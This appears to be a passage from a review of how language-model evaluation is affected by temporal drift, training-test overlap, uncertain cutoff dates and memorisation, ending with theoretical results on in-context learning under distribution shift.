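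Text also changes with time. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, pretrained a separate small model, with 411 million parameters, on web text from each year between 2013 and the early 2020s or later, depending on the collection. They measured

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. If a model trained on 2015 text had a loss of 2.70 on 2020 text, and one trained on 2020 text had 2.60, the excess would be 0.10. Excess loss grew steadily with the distance between the years. It was larger for models tested on later text than for models tested on earlier text, and deployed models always face later text. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), earlier studies had also found that models do worse on text from after their training period, and that making them larger does not by itself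 solve the problem.

A model's score can vary by year for reasons other than a lack of recent data. Thomas and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on questions grouped by year. From earlier to later years, its accuracy fell on predicting which papers a scientific article cites but rose on questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020. All of that news is much older than the model, so the rise must reflect changes in the questions or in how well the training data cover each year.

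Across 19 open models and 12 dated datasets, one year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average score over all past years. Recent labels were also more useful in a task on classifying software vulnerabilities. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same number of labelled examples from either the latest year or all earlier years, and the latest examples gave 2.6 points more accuracy on the following year's cases.

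### Overlap between training and test text

Hendrycks, Awadalla, Si and their colleagues called a test set shifted if it differed from the task's labelled training data, but it could still be close to the pretraining text. BERT, for example, was pretrained on Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages and of several of the shifted datasets. Web text can also include the test questions, their answers or close copies, much as LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of ImageNet's test sketches. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, are easy to find online. Most developers of leading language models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it for copies.

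One way around this is to test on material written after a model's training data were collected. In *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine current models puzzles from an online community. Accuracy was 6 to 24 points lower on puzzles posted in May and June 2026 than on older ones. Only 56 puzzles were new, so each score on them has a standard error of about 6 points, and three of the models were trained on data that ran into June. Sharma and colleagues also point out that the newer puzzles may be harder.

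The cutoff date is often uncertain too. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the dates that developers publish, the dates that models output when prompted, and dates estimated from what the models know. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer published January 2025, the model output April 2024, and the test suggested two knowledge boundaries, in February 2023 and December 2024.

Even with a reliable date, whether scores drop after the cutoff depends on how the questions are written. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to turn theorems from recent mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 questions. Eight models did no worse on papers from after their cutoffs, scoring 2.2 points higher on average. But when models had to fill in missing words in abstracts of papers from the same source, scores fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points on one set of papers and 3.5 to 5.3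 on another. Rewording coding problems that had shown a clear drop also removed most of it.

To see why, Zhang and colleagues used OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public, and picked 40 papers from that data. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 31 of the 40 fill-in-the-blank questions but for only 7 of the 40 rewritten ones. A drop after the cutoff can therefore indicate that a model remembers the wording, but the absence of a drop does not show that the material was new to the model.

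*Hubble* (2025) measured the effect of overlap by inserting test questions into models' pretraining data. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, the models did not transfer what they had learned to matching questions that differed by a word or two. On a test about sentences with omitted words, a normal model scored close to zero, while models trained on some of the questions got more than half right, including questions that had never been inserted. Overlap can therefore teach a model a type of task as well as particular answers.

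Altered versions of familiar tests reveal other signs of memorisation. *LastingBench* (2025) rewrote questions to contradict the originals, and Claude 3 Haiku still gave its original answer to 40% of those from one dataset. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found that two 7-billion-parameter models lost accuracy when science questions were merely reworded. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than repeated old answers, since a paraphrase can also make a question less clear.

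*MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and teaches the new rules through examples in the prompt. If the examples show that every sum is one larger than usual, 2 + 3 should give 6. Models often answered 5, and weaker ones kept doing so even with many examples. In-context learning leaves pretrained knowledge intact, which is a disadvantage when that knowledge is wrong for the task.

### When in-context learning should withstand a shift

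Recent theory makes the role of the pretraining tasks precise. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, studied a transformer that pretrains on many prediction tasks of varying difficulty. Each task comes with n solved examples, and the model must predict one more answer. They compared its error on new tasks with that of a predictor that already knows the true rule, and proved that

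extra error ≤ 4R · √((χ² + 1) · E) + 2B.

R is the largest size that a correct average answer can have. E measures how far the transformer falls short of the best possible predictor on the pretraining tasks, and B is that best predictor's own error on the new tasks, which shrinks as the prompt gets longer. The shift enters the first term through χ², which for a finite list of tasks is given by

χ² + 1 = Σ (share of the task in use)² / (share of the task in pretraining).

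Suppose 90% of the pretraining tasks were easy and 10% hard, and these shares are reversed in use. Then χ² + 1 = 0.1²/0.9 + 0.9²/0.1 = 8.1, and the first term is 2.8 times as large as without a shift. A larger model with more pretraining data reduces E and can make this term as small as desired. If pretraining had included no hard tasks, the sum would be infinite and the theorem would give no guarantee. The theorem therefore needs the tasks met in use to have appeared in pretraining, which is an in-support condition on tasks instead of inputs.

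The proof covers numerical prediction by a sufficiently large transformer with enough pretraining. It does not establish which tasks lie within the range of a real language model's training text, and nobody can calculate χ² without access to that text.

Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, analysed a much simpler model with a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that decides how much weight each earlier token gets. A temperature τ controls how evenly it spreads this weight. With scores of 2 and 1 for two tokens, the weights are 73% and 27% at τ = 1, and 56% and 44% at τ = 4. For linear prediction tasks, where each answer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, they showed that the error is

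error(τ) = a/τ² − b/τ + c,

which is lowest at τ = 2a/b. The numbers a, b and c depend on the pretrained weights and on the inputs, tasks and noise that the model meets in use, so the formula shows how each kind of shift affects the best temperature:

- **Noise:** noisier examples in the prompt increase a but leave b unchanged, so the best temperature rises. If a goes from 1 to 2 while b stays at 2, the best τ goes from 1 to 2, and changing it lowers the error by 0.5.
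- **Inputs:** if the inputs average zero and there is little noise, doubling their variance multiplies a by 8 and b by 4, so the best temperature doubles.
- **Tasks:** if the weights in the true rule average zero and become twice as large, a and b both quadruple when there is no noise. The best temperature stays the same, although the error itself grows.

Demir and Doğan also improved the answers of the older language models GPT-2 and Llama 2 by adjusting the temperature τ when some examples in the prompt were noisy. The formula for τ requires knowing what the new data look like, so a developer without that knowledge would have to choose τ using labelled examples from the new setting.
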